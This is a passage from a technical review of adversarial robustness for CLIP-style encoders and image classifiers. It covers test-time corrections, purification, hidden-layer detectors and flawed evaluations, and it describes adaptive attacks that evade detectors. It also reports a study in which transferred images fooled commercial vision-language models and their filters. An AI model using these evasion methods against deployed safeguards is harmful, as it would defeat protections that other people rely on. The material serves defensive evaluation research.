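Across 16 datasets, TTC raised average accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8% on average, but from 59.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet. Against attacks at 4/255, TTC needed five steps to reach 20.6%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 34.0%. A defender therefore has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be. TTC also works with robust encoders, raising FARE's accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%.

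The attackers in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that TTC was in place. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences. They describe an attack whose loss includes an approximate counterattack step, but give no results for it. An attacker may also exploit the test that decides whether to correct an image. *ATAC* (2025), which presents a later correction method for CLIP, describes an attack of this kind that alters an image so that it triggers the correction and still gets the wrong label.

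### Purifying the CLIP embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) corrects the embedding itself, which avoids running the encoder again. It tries to move the embedding towards a region where clean embeddings are common. One version, CLIPure-Cos, uses the text "a photo of a.", with the class name left out, as a guide to what images in general look like. It takes ten steps that aim to raise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and this text. The other version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model that can generate CLIP embeddings, and moves the image's embedding in the direction that increases its likelihood under this model.

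At first the results looked exceptional. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos had 95.6% clean accuracy and 91.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, far above the 75.28% for the most robust model in Bunzel's list. It took only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone. CLIPure-Diff had 95.2% clean accuracy and 88.0% under attack, and took about 28 times as long as CLIP.

These robust accuracies came from a mistake in the evaluation. To attack the whole system, PGD needs the gradient of the final output with respect to each pixel, including each pixel's effect through the correction. CLIPure's correction steps are based on gradients, so the attack has to calculate how those gradients change with the pixels. The evaluation code did not record this dependence, so the attack used incomplete gradients.

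As a simplified example, suppose the embedding is a single number z, and the correction returns z + 30g(z), where g(z) is the gradient that the correction follows. If g falls by 0.1 when z rises by 1, the corrected value changes by 1 − 30 × 0.1 = −2. An attack that treats g as a constant calculates a change of +1 instead, so it pushes the input in the wrong direction and fails, which makes the defence look robust.

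*TARO* (2026) repeated the AutoAttack test with complete gradients. Zhang and colleagues also corrected their own paper and added a test with Square Attack, which tries random changes and observes the model's scores instead of using gradients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, incomplete gradients | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| AutoAttack, complete gradients | 0.0% | 0.0% |
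| Square Attack | 3.3% | 74.6% |

Zhang and colleagues also tried BPDA, an attack that runs the correction normally but replaces its gradient with a simple approximation. This reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%. They now describe both versions as fundamentally vulnerable to white-box attacks, but still say that CLIPure-Diff works against attackers who can only query the model. Its average accuracy under Square Attack was about 60% across 13 datasets. Their claim that this is far better than FARE and TeCoA is doubtful. Robust training normally changes clean accuracy a great deal, yet their table lists exactly the same clean accuracy for both robust encoders as for CLIPure-Cos on every dataset.

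CLIPure-Cos seems to have barely changed the embeddings. Its average accuracy under Square Attack was 3.56%, compared with 3.61% for CLIP alone, and its clean accuracy was also nearly identical to CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues explain that the gradient of a cosine similarity is always at right angles to the embedding, and that their step size was so large that the embedding swung back and forth. After an even number of steps, it pointed in nearly its original direction.

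In the original results on Stanford Cars, CLIPure-Diff's accuracy rose from 65.9% at a budget of 2/255 to 66.3% at 4/255, which was a warning sign because a larger budget can't make the best attack weaker. *TARO* concludes only that researchers need to test corrections of this kind with complete gradients, not that they are bound to fail.

### Contrastive spectral rectification

TTC only pushes the embedding away from a suspicious point. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, also specify where it should go. An image is a mixture of low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and higher frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. When they gradually removed the higher frequencies, the embeddings of clean images changed slowly, but those of attacked images changed sharply.

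They found that CLIP is especially sensitive to the middle and high frequencies, so an attack can do more damage there with a small budget. An attack that used only low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to match the damage of a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the image.

Contrastive spectral rectification (CSR) starts by blurring the image and comparing the two embeddings. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image alone. Otherwise it looks for a change δ of up to 4/255 that maximises

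sim(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − sim(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where x_low is the blurred image and sim is cosine similarity. The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred image, and the second pushes it away from the attacked one. If one candidate has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, its score is 0.3. Another with 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.5, so CSR prefers it. The search takes three steps and keeps the best candidate. The blurred image serves only as a guide, because using it directly would lose detail that CLIP needs to distinguish similar classes.

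On datasets of general objects, accuracy under attack was 69.8% with both terms, 51.6% with only the pull and 44.7% with only the push.

Across 16 datasets, CSR had 62.9% accuracy on clean images and 58.1% under a PGD attack at 1/255. TTC had 55.0% and 24.5%, and CLIP alone had 63.6% on clean images. CSR took 4.2 milliseconds for a clean image and 26.2 for an attacked one, or about 15 on average if half the images are attacked. TTC averaged about 35 milliseconds, and CLIP alone took 3.4.

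The attacks were computed on CLIP without any defence, which makes every defence in the comparison look stronger. FARE's accuracy on general objects fell only from 66.6% to 65.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. When Schlarmann and colleagues aimed the attack at FARE, with the same budget, its ImageNet accuracy fell by more than half. Nie and colleagues report no attack computed through CSR. Although the AutoAttack test was not designed to defeat TTC, TTC's accuracy was below 1% on every group of datasets.

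In four of the 16 datasets, CSR was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. On aircraft photographs, for example, its accuracy was 22.7% without an attack and 31.2% with one. True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. Nie and colleagues suggest that an attack contains information about the direction of the class boundary, and that CSR can use this information.

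*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) treats such results as a sign of label leakage. The usual test pushes every image away from its correct class, even if the model already misclassifies it. A correction that reverses the push can then carry a misclassified image into the correct class. A real attacker would have left that image alone, so the extra correct answers aren't evidence of robustness. DefendCLIP, another correction method, reached an apparent accuracy of 85.3% under attack with a model whose clean accuracy was 66.5%, and its accuracy peaked under the strongest attack. CSR's results fit the same pattern, so some of its robust accuracy may come from leakage.

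Some attacks also remain after blurring. CSR worked well against an attack confined to a small patch, with 57.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but its accuracy fell to 3.7% against an attack that adjusted the colours of the whole image. The blurred image kept the altered colours, so CSR pulled the embedding towards the wrong place.

### Regenerating images for ImageBind

In a shared embedding space, an attack can change the meaning of an image for many systems at once. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., 2025) studies this problem in ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text, sound and other data in one space. The attacker chooses a text, such as "a man in a prison cell", and uses PGD to move the image's embedding close to the text's.

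The altered images still looked the same, and an image classifier recognised 77% of them, compared with 85% of the originals. But their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.11 to those of the original images, and their average similarity to the attacker's target text rose from 0.09 to 0.72. A system that relies on the embedding would therefore respond to the attacker's text instead of the visible image.

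To measure the consequences, Akbarian and colleagues gave the embeddings to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings, and had a classifier label each one. Even without an attack, only 42% of the pictures got the correct label, because the process loses detail. After an attack, none did, and 62% got the attacker's label.

The defence passes the image through a variational autoencoder (VAE) before ImageBind receives it. The VAE compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, adds some randomness and rebuilds the image from the result. The compression keeps the main content but tends to remove tiny, carefully arranged changes. A single pass raised the similarity between the image's embedding and the clean embedding from 0.11 to 0.82, and reduced its similarity to the attacker's target from 0.72 to 0.12.

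The embedding was then close to normal, but only 22% of the pictures generated from it got the correct label. Akbarian and colleagues therefore regenerate the image ten times, run each version through the rest of the system and take the most common label. If three versions are labeled "cat" and the other seven get seven different labels, the answer is "cat". The table shows how often the correct label and the attacker's label came first, with the share in the top five in brackets.

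| Condition | Correct label | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 42% (66%) | 0% (1%) |
| Attack, no defence | 0% (0%) | 62% (90%) |
| Attack, one regeneration | 22% (47%) | 0% (2%) |
| Attack, ten regenerations and a vote | 43% (68%) | 0% (2%) |
| No attack, ten regenerations and a vote | 46% (73%) | 0% (2%) |

The vote restored accuracy to the level the undefended system reaches when it is not under attack. Using more than ten regenerations made little further difference. The defence also beat simple changes to the image. The best of these, a random shift, rotation or similar distortion, gave 32% accuracy under attack. But it did better than a single VAE regeneration, and Akbarian and colleagues do not report testing it with ten votes, so the defence's advantage may come more from voting than from the VAE.

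The VAE's measured running time is 0.3 seconds, less than 2% of the 18.3 seconds the whole system needs. This comparison doesn't seem to include the time needed to run the rest of the system on all ten versions, which could be much longer unless the versions run in parallel.

Akbarian and colleagues let an attack pass through the VAE and counted it as successful if the image's similarity to the target reached 0.8 within 3,000 steps. Attacks generally succeeded in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but every attack failed with it, and most ended with a similarity below 0.19.

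This is better evidence than a test in which the attacker ignores the correction, but it does not prove that the system is robust. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients, and CLIPure showed that an attack can fail for that reason while the system remains vulnerable. BPDA would be a natural next test because a VAE's output closely resembles its input. An attacker could run the VAE normally but calculate the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged.

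Simpler ways of cleaning an image have worked poorly against attackers who could plan for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the defence to 8.3% against those who did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

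## Do detectors withstand an attacker who knows about them?

Most attacks in the detection experiments above were designed only to change the classifier's label, with no constraint to keep the embedding normal. Sceptics argue that the abnormal embeddings are a by-product of those attacks, and that an attacker who knows about the detector can find adversarial examples whose embeddings are normal.

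Let s be the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold above which it flags an input. An ordinary attack on an input x only needs a change δ that stays within the budget and makes the label wrong. An adaptive attack must also satisfy s(x + δ) ≤ τ. This extra condition can only reduce the number of changes that work, so adding a detector never makes the attacker's task easier. But the detector gives protection only if hardly any such changes remain, or if they are very hard to find. Experiments can't easily establish this, because an attack may fail due to a poor search method even when such changes exist.

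### Adversarial examples with ordinary embeddings

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues produced adversarial examples that would probably evade a density test like the one Feinman and colleagues proposed a year later. They took two unrelated photographs, such as one of a car and one of a dog, and changed the car photograph by at most 10/255 per pixel to bring its embedding as close as possible to the dog's. The result still looked like the car, with no visible trace of the dog.

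In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, altering the images reduced the average distance between their embeddings and those of their target photographs in the last hidden layer to 12% of its original value. The network assigned 95 of 100 altered images to the target's class and none to the original's class. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the target also had the same three nearest neighbours.

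Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the new embeddings were outliers. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to a sample of the target's neighbours, and the altered images matched it about as well as other natural images nearby. But attacks that aimed only to change the label often produced embeddings some way from their nearest neighbours. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that whether an altered image's embedding is an outlier depends on the attacker's goal.

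The same attack worked about as well on networks with random weights, so the weakness may come partly from the structure of deep networks and not from what they learn. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) also found it easy to construct pairs of images that look completely different but have nearly identical embeddings.

These experiments did not include a detector. The attack matched the embedding at one chosen layer, but images reconstructed from earlier layers still looked more like the car, so methods that compare layers might still detect it. The attack was also less reliable on handwritten digits and on the small images of CIFAR-10. In some of those cases, it worked only with changes so large that traces of the target became visible. Many detector experiments use these datasets, so the detectors still had to be tested directly.

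### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against an attacker who knew the detector. The attacker could defeat all ten, and on CIFAR-10 the changes to the images were always too small to see. Three of the ten detectors examined the classifier's hidden layers.

Metzen and colleagues' detector was a separate neural network that took the output of one of the classifier's hidden layers and labeled the input as clean or adversarial. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of examples from their own attack, which was not designed to evade it, with a false positive rate of 28%. When they modified the attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, it defeated the detector completely. The average L2 size of the change to the input rose by only 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227.

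The second detector, by Li and Li, applied principal component analysis to each convolutional layer and flagged an input if any layer looked abnormal. Li and Li had reported that the test on the first layer caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet without any false alarms. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat that experiment, but they found that on CIFAR-10 the same test caught 56% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images. With all the layers combined, the false positive rate was 98%. On CIFAR-10, the detector therefore failed even against an attacker who did not know about it.

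The third was the kernel density test of Feinman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals, so the test could not work. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for most adversarial images on the same dataset, but with a different network and attack settings. The density signal therefore seems unreliable even when the attack isn't designed to suppress it.

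On handwritten digits, the density test detected ordinary attacks. An adaptive attack got past it, but the average change to the image grew from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice it.

Forcing attackers to make larger changes is arguably still useful for digits, but less so for photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.227 to a CIFAR-10 image typically shifts each value by about one step out of 255.

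The hardest detector to evade was Feinman and colleagues' other measure, which records how much the output varies when random units are switched off. An adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 needed changes about five times as large as before, or roughly five steps per value, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

The researchers' first adaptive attack on the detector failed, with 60% of the adversarial examples still detected. They found that the attack's loss function was hard to optimise, so they replaced it with one that worked on several randomised copies of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to withstand an informed attacker.

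### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues tested LID with an adaptive attack that tried to keep the LID score low, and it never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attack failed because the score depends on an image's nearest neighbours, which change as the image changes. A step that seems to help with the current neighbours may therefore not help with the new ones.

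Athalye and colleagues got past LID without addressing this problem. A standard Carlini-Wagner attack stops when the wrong class scores just above the others, but an attacker can require it to lead by a margin κ, called the confidence. They generated high-confidence examples without including LID in the attack, using changes of at most 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as clean, compared with 98% of the images that really were clean, so it was almost useless against this attack.

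They acknowledge that Ma and colleagues did not intend LID as a defence. The result still matters for the claim that adversarial examples have a high LID, which may be true only of certain attacks. Confidence alone doesn't explain the failure, since LID had easily detected the version of BIM that continues well past the class boundary.

One possible remedy is to train the detector on high-confidence examples, which Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, first with a detector trained at the same confidence as the attack and then with one trained on all five confidence levels.

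| Confidence κ | AUROC, same level | Detection rate, same level | Detection rate, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 42% |

Training the detector at the confidence level the attacker used helped, giving an AUROC of 0.83, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a defender can't know which level an attacker will choose, and training on all of them lowered the detection rate for the attacks that were easiest to detect to that of the hardest. Lu and colleagues do not report the corresponding false positive rates, so the AUROC values are easier to interpret than the detection rates.

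LID also performed poorly against an attack that penalises the sum of the pixel changes as well as their L2 size. Against one version of this attack, LID had an AUROC of 0.82 and a detection rate of 43%, even with the attack's confidence set to zero and the detector trained on the same attack.

### Adaptive attacks after 2018

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence were testing it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They selected 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences, including several detectors. Nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences.

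The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had used attacks that aimed to maximise a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could end with an image that did not fool the system.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked several detectors with the method of Sabour and colleagues. They chose a natural image from another class and gave the attacked image a similar embedding at a hidden layer. Because a detector should normally accept the natural image, this can defeat the detector without the attacker analysing its score.

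No single attack would have worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They were judging the fixed attack programs of 2020, so their conclusion doesn't settle how much of an adaptive attack AI agents can automate now.

Part of the difficulty for an attacker is having to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. The usual method combines the classifier's loss and the detector's score in a weighted sum. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that this often wastes part of the perturbation budget. For example, if a detector flags scores above 0.5, an attack might lower the score to 0.1 while the classifier still gives the correct label. The attack could have stopped at 0.5 and used the rest of the budget to change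 the label.

The attack has two goals, changing the label and keeping the suspicion score low, and it works only on the one it has not yet met. One version, selective PGD, switches between the goals. Another, orthogonal PGD, also avoids steps that would undo progress on the other goal. By analogy, if moving north-east would help to change the label but moving east would raise the suspicion score, the attack would go north.

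Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had broken. The Honeypot defence plants weaknesses in a network during training so that attacks tend to exploit them, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the hidden activations. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on hidden activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the outputs of two networks, and the SPAM detector checks for statistical irregularities between neighbouring pixels.

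The table shows the share of attacks that both made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label and evaded the detector. The detector's false positive rate was 5%, and the figures for the new attacks come from the better of the two versions.

| Detector | Original evaluation, budget 0.01 | New attack, 0.01 | New attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
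| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% |

Even when the detectors' thresholds were strict enough to produce a 50% false positive rate, between 62% and 98% of attacks at 8/255 still succeeded. For Honeypot, the results table lists a success rate of 92%, but the accompanying text gives a figure above 99.9%.

The researchers who designed Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detectors. The SPAM result is weaker evidence because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network instead of its original classifier.

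They also warned other researchers not to apply their attack blindly. Results from Yun and colleagues support this warning. Their detector withstood orthogonal PGD better than it withstood an attack using a single combined loss, so testing it only against orthogonal PGD would have made it look stronger than it was.

### Attackers with less knowledge

Many real attackers will not have a copy of the detector, so a defender might object that these tests are too harsh. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, such as the trained weights, but they think a realistic test should at least let the attacker submit inputs to the network and know its design and training method.

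The 2017 tests suggest that keeping a detector's weights secret gives limited protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of Metzen and colleagues' type on separate halves of a set of digit images. Assuming the attacker knew the classifier, they attacked one detector and tried the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 84% of the time, and 98% when the changes to the images were 28% larger. Against the density test, an attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did as well as one who knew the detector exactly.

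Attackers who also lack the classifier's weights have a harder task. Lu and colleagues generated adversarial examples on one network and used them against another that had an LID detector. On handwritten digits, about 68% of the examples from their strongest attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged at most 23% of the examples from any attack. That rate understates the detector's performance, because the classifier still labelled most of the examples correctly and there was often no successful attack to detect.

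Transferred attacks have become more effective against some large commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models to alter images, then gave them to vision-language models whose weights they did not have, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get models to misidentify people or accept images that a filter should reject, with success rates from 22% to 100% across six models.

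The study did not test detectors, and its attacks were not designed to evade them, so a detector that works only against zero-knowledge attackers might have caught some of the attacks. But the study points out that attackers can test their images privately, through a programming interface or a private account, before using them in public. An attacker could learn that a detector had rejected an image and try another.

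### Was the attack strong enough?

Since a weak attack can make any defence look good, evaluators need ways to check the attack itself. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the weights works better than one with access.
- Random changes fool the network when the gradient-based attack cannot.
- The attack does not reach 100% success even when it may change the image without limit.
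- A larger perturbation budget does not increase the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on, often unintentionally. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Signs of disrupted gradients do not appear in every flawed evaluation, so their absence is only weak evidence that an evaluation is sound.

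In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a more direct check, in which they plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack can find it.

The test keeps the encoder and replaces the classification head. For a clean image x, the evaluator generates many randomly altered copies inside the perturbation budget and usually one at the edge of the budget. The evaluator then trains a new linear head to put x and the inner copies in class 0 and the edge copy in class 1. If the head separates them perfectly, the edge copy is an adversarial example for x, because it lies within the budget and gets a different label. The evaluator runs the original attack on this new classifier and repeats the process for many images. If the attack succeeds on only 4 of 100 images, the score is 0.04, and the attack's failure against the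 real defence is very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

The planted example must not be too easy to find, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack makes. To pass, an attack should do much better than the random changes and needs a score of at least 0.95.

For a detector, the planted example must be one that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely flag anything on the new task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. A second test therefore reverses the goal and requires the attack to find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector does not search for such examples. A sound evaluation must pass both tests.

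Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to 13 published defences that stronger attacks could break. The original evaluations of 11 failed. Three of the defences were detectors. One of these, by Yang and colleagues, examined hidden activations and had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its original attack scored 0.26 on the first test and 0.63 on the reversed one, and the code showed that the attack had ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that imitated the embedding of a natural image. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

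Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack started from the network's own label even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes and made the network look more robust. The planted task couldn't reveal this error because the new head always labels the clean image correctly.

A defence that fails the test may still be strong, but the evidence for its strength is weak. The method also needs changes for classifiers without a linear head, such as DkNN.

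### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

The most promising reply to the sceptics is to train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this with RADAR, a method that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to label images as clean or adversarial. This second network trains first on ordinary PGD attacks, then for 20 more passes on orthogonal PGD attacks aimed at both networks, with new attacks generated as the detector improves.

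The experiments used six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes from ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. After the first stage, every detector had an AUROC of 1 against ordinary PGD. Against selective and orthogonal PGD, most had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

After the second stage, four of the six designs had an average AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false positive rate, no adaptive attack on these four succeeded on any of the three datasets. The detectors also worked well with classifiers they had not been trained with. These results are far better than those of earlier detectors. They are consistent with the failures of 2017, because the detectors that failed then had not been trained on adaptive attacks.

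However, the results include one of the warning signs described above, because attacks generally became less successful as the budget grew. At smaller budgets, up to 17% of them succeeded against some detectors. A larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, so these attacks must be failing to find some adversarial examples.

The attack's loss also stopped improving after a few steps once the detector had trained on adaptive attacks. The RADAR paper interprets this as a sign of robustness, but the loss would also stop improving if the attack's search had become stuck. Planted examples, or different kinds of attack from those used in training, could help distinguish the two explanations.

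RADAR's detector takes the image itself as input, so its success may not carry over to detectors that use the classifier's embedding. The closest comparison is the attack cluster of Joe and colleagues, against which 40% of adaptive attacks still succeeded at the training budget.

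## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

If computing time is ignored, detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that an image was altered, not find its right label. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that works against every change up to size ε can build a classifier that works against every change up to ε/2. The classifier may be far too slow to run, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

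The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. The condition on the clean version rules out a system that rejects everything. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which the system is robust.

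### Building a classifier from a detector

Suppose the system is robust at 8/255 on a photograph x of a cat, and an attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂. The new classifier first runs the system on x̂. If the system returns a label, the classifier outputs it. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and outputs the label the system gives that image.

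Such an image always exists, because x itself lies within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find another image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255,

where d is the distance between two images. Since the system is robust at 8/255, it must either reject x′ or label it "cat". It accepted x′, so the label is "cat". If the system accepts x̂ straight away, that label is also correct, because x̂ is well within 8/255 of x.

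This works for every image on which the system is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε, and its clean accuracy is at least as high as the system's.

The search makes the classifier slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can move up to four steps in either direction, which gives 9³⁰⁷² candidates, or about 10²⁹³¹. A good search method would not check them all, but for a deep network no efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image.

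Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair it. A simple code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two digits flip, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. If only one flips, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearer codeword. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. In the theorem, clean images are like codewords and an attack is like noise.

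### The converse and certified detectors

The theorem also has a converse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves a cat image by ε and the detector accepts the result as "dog". Then the classifier must label everything within ε/2 of the altered image "dog". That includes the midpoint between the two images, which is also within ε/2 of the original image, so the classifier is not robust at ε/2 on the original image.

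This construction lowers clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean images that lie close to a class boundary. The detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For the most robust model in Bunzel's list, clean accuracy would fall from 93.6% to 75.28%, which is the model's robust accuracy at 8/255. The detector would work at 16/255.

A certified classifier makes a fast version of this detector possible. For each input it can certify, the classifier provides a proof that no change within a given distance alters the label. The detector accepts only certified inputs. Certification sometimes fails even when no change within that distance would alter the label, so the fast version rejects more inputs than necessary.

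Results for certified systems fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from 2020 had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector from 2021 had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that the results did not have to match the theorem, because slow computation clearly helps with certification. In principle, one could check every image within the perturbation budget.

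### What published detectors implied

The theorem gives a quick way to judge a detector's results. Tramèr considers a hypothetical detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but in 2021 the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The gap has probably narrowed since then. The most robust model in Bunzel's list must score between 75.28% and 93.6% at 4/255, and the midpoint of that range is about 84%.

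Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers gave detection rates instead of robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr used the cautious estimate

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false positive rate − share of attacks missed − clean error.

A detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a 20% false positive rate, missed 19% of attacks and worked with a classifier that mislabelled 5% of clean images. These error rates add up to 44%, so the detector and classifier together have a robust accuracy of at least 56%.

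For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more accurate than the best known one. Six of the 12 use hidden-layer embeddings. They include four detectors from earlier sections, as well as that of Raghuram and colleagues and one by Miller and colleagues:

| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | With detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
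| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |

Researchers had tested most of these detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats the results as if they held against every attack. Some of the original papers claimed less than that, but the analysis still shows that the published figures are very unlikely to hold against an informed attacker.

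Even a detector tested with adaptive attacks can fail the check. Raghuram and colleagues reported good results on handwritten digits for L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace the original image with that other digit.

The same check casts doubt on RADAR's results. RADAR stopped every adaptive attack at 16/255 on four network designs, with a 5% false positive rate. Combined with a classifier that is 90% accurate on clean images, this would imply at least 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the best model in Bunzel's list. This adds to the earlier signs that the attacks on RADAR missed some adversarial examples. The result for Yun and colleagues' detector is much more plausible, because it withstood adaptive attacks at 8/255 on less than a quarter of images.

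### What the theorem leaves open

A fast detector could exist where no fast robust classifier is known. The theorem would then give only a slow classifier, which may not be surprising if slow classifiers are easier to build. Tramèr doubts that they are easier to build, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation. For example, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only at test time.

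Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. Their proof concerns generative tasks and depends on several cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't establish that extra computation would help classify photographs.

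They also show that if the attacker has quadratically more computing power than the defender, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all the defenders in a class. This result doesn't determine which of the two exists for a particular task.

Tramèr's theorem also covers only changes measured by a true distance. The size of an adversarial patch, usually the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If one patch changes the top left corner of an image and another changes the bottom right, the combined change is not a single patch of twice the size. The proof therefore does not apply to patches, and detecting them could be much easier than classifying patched images correctly.

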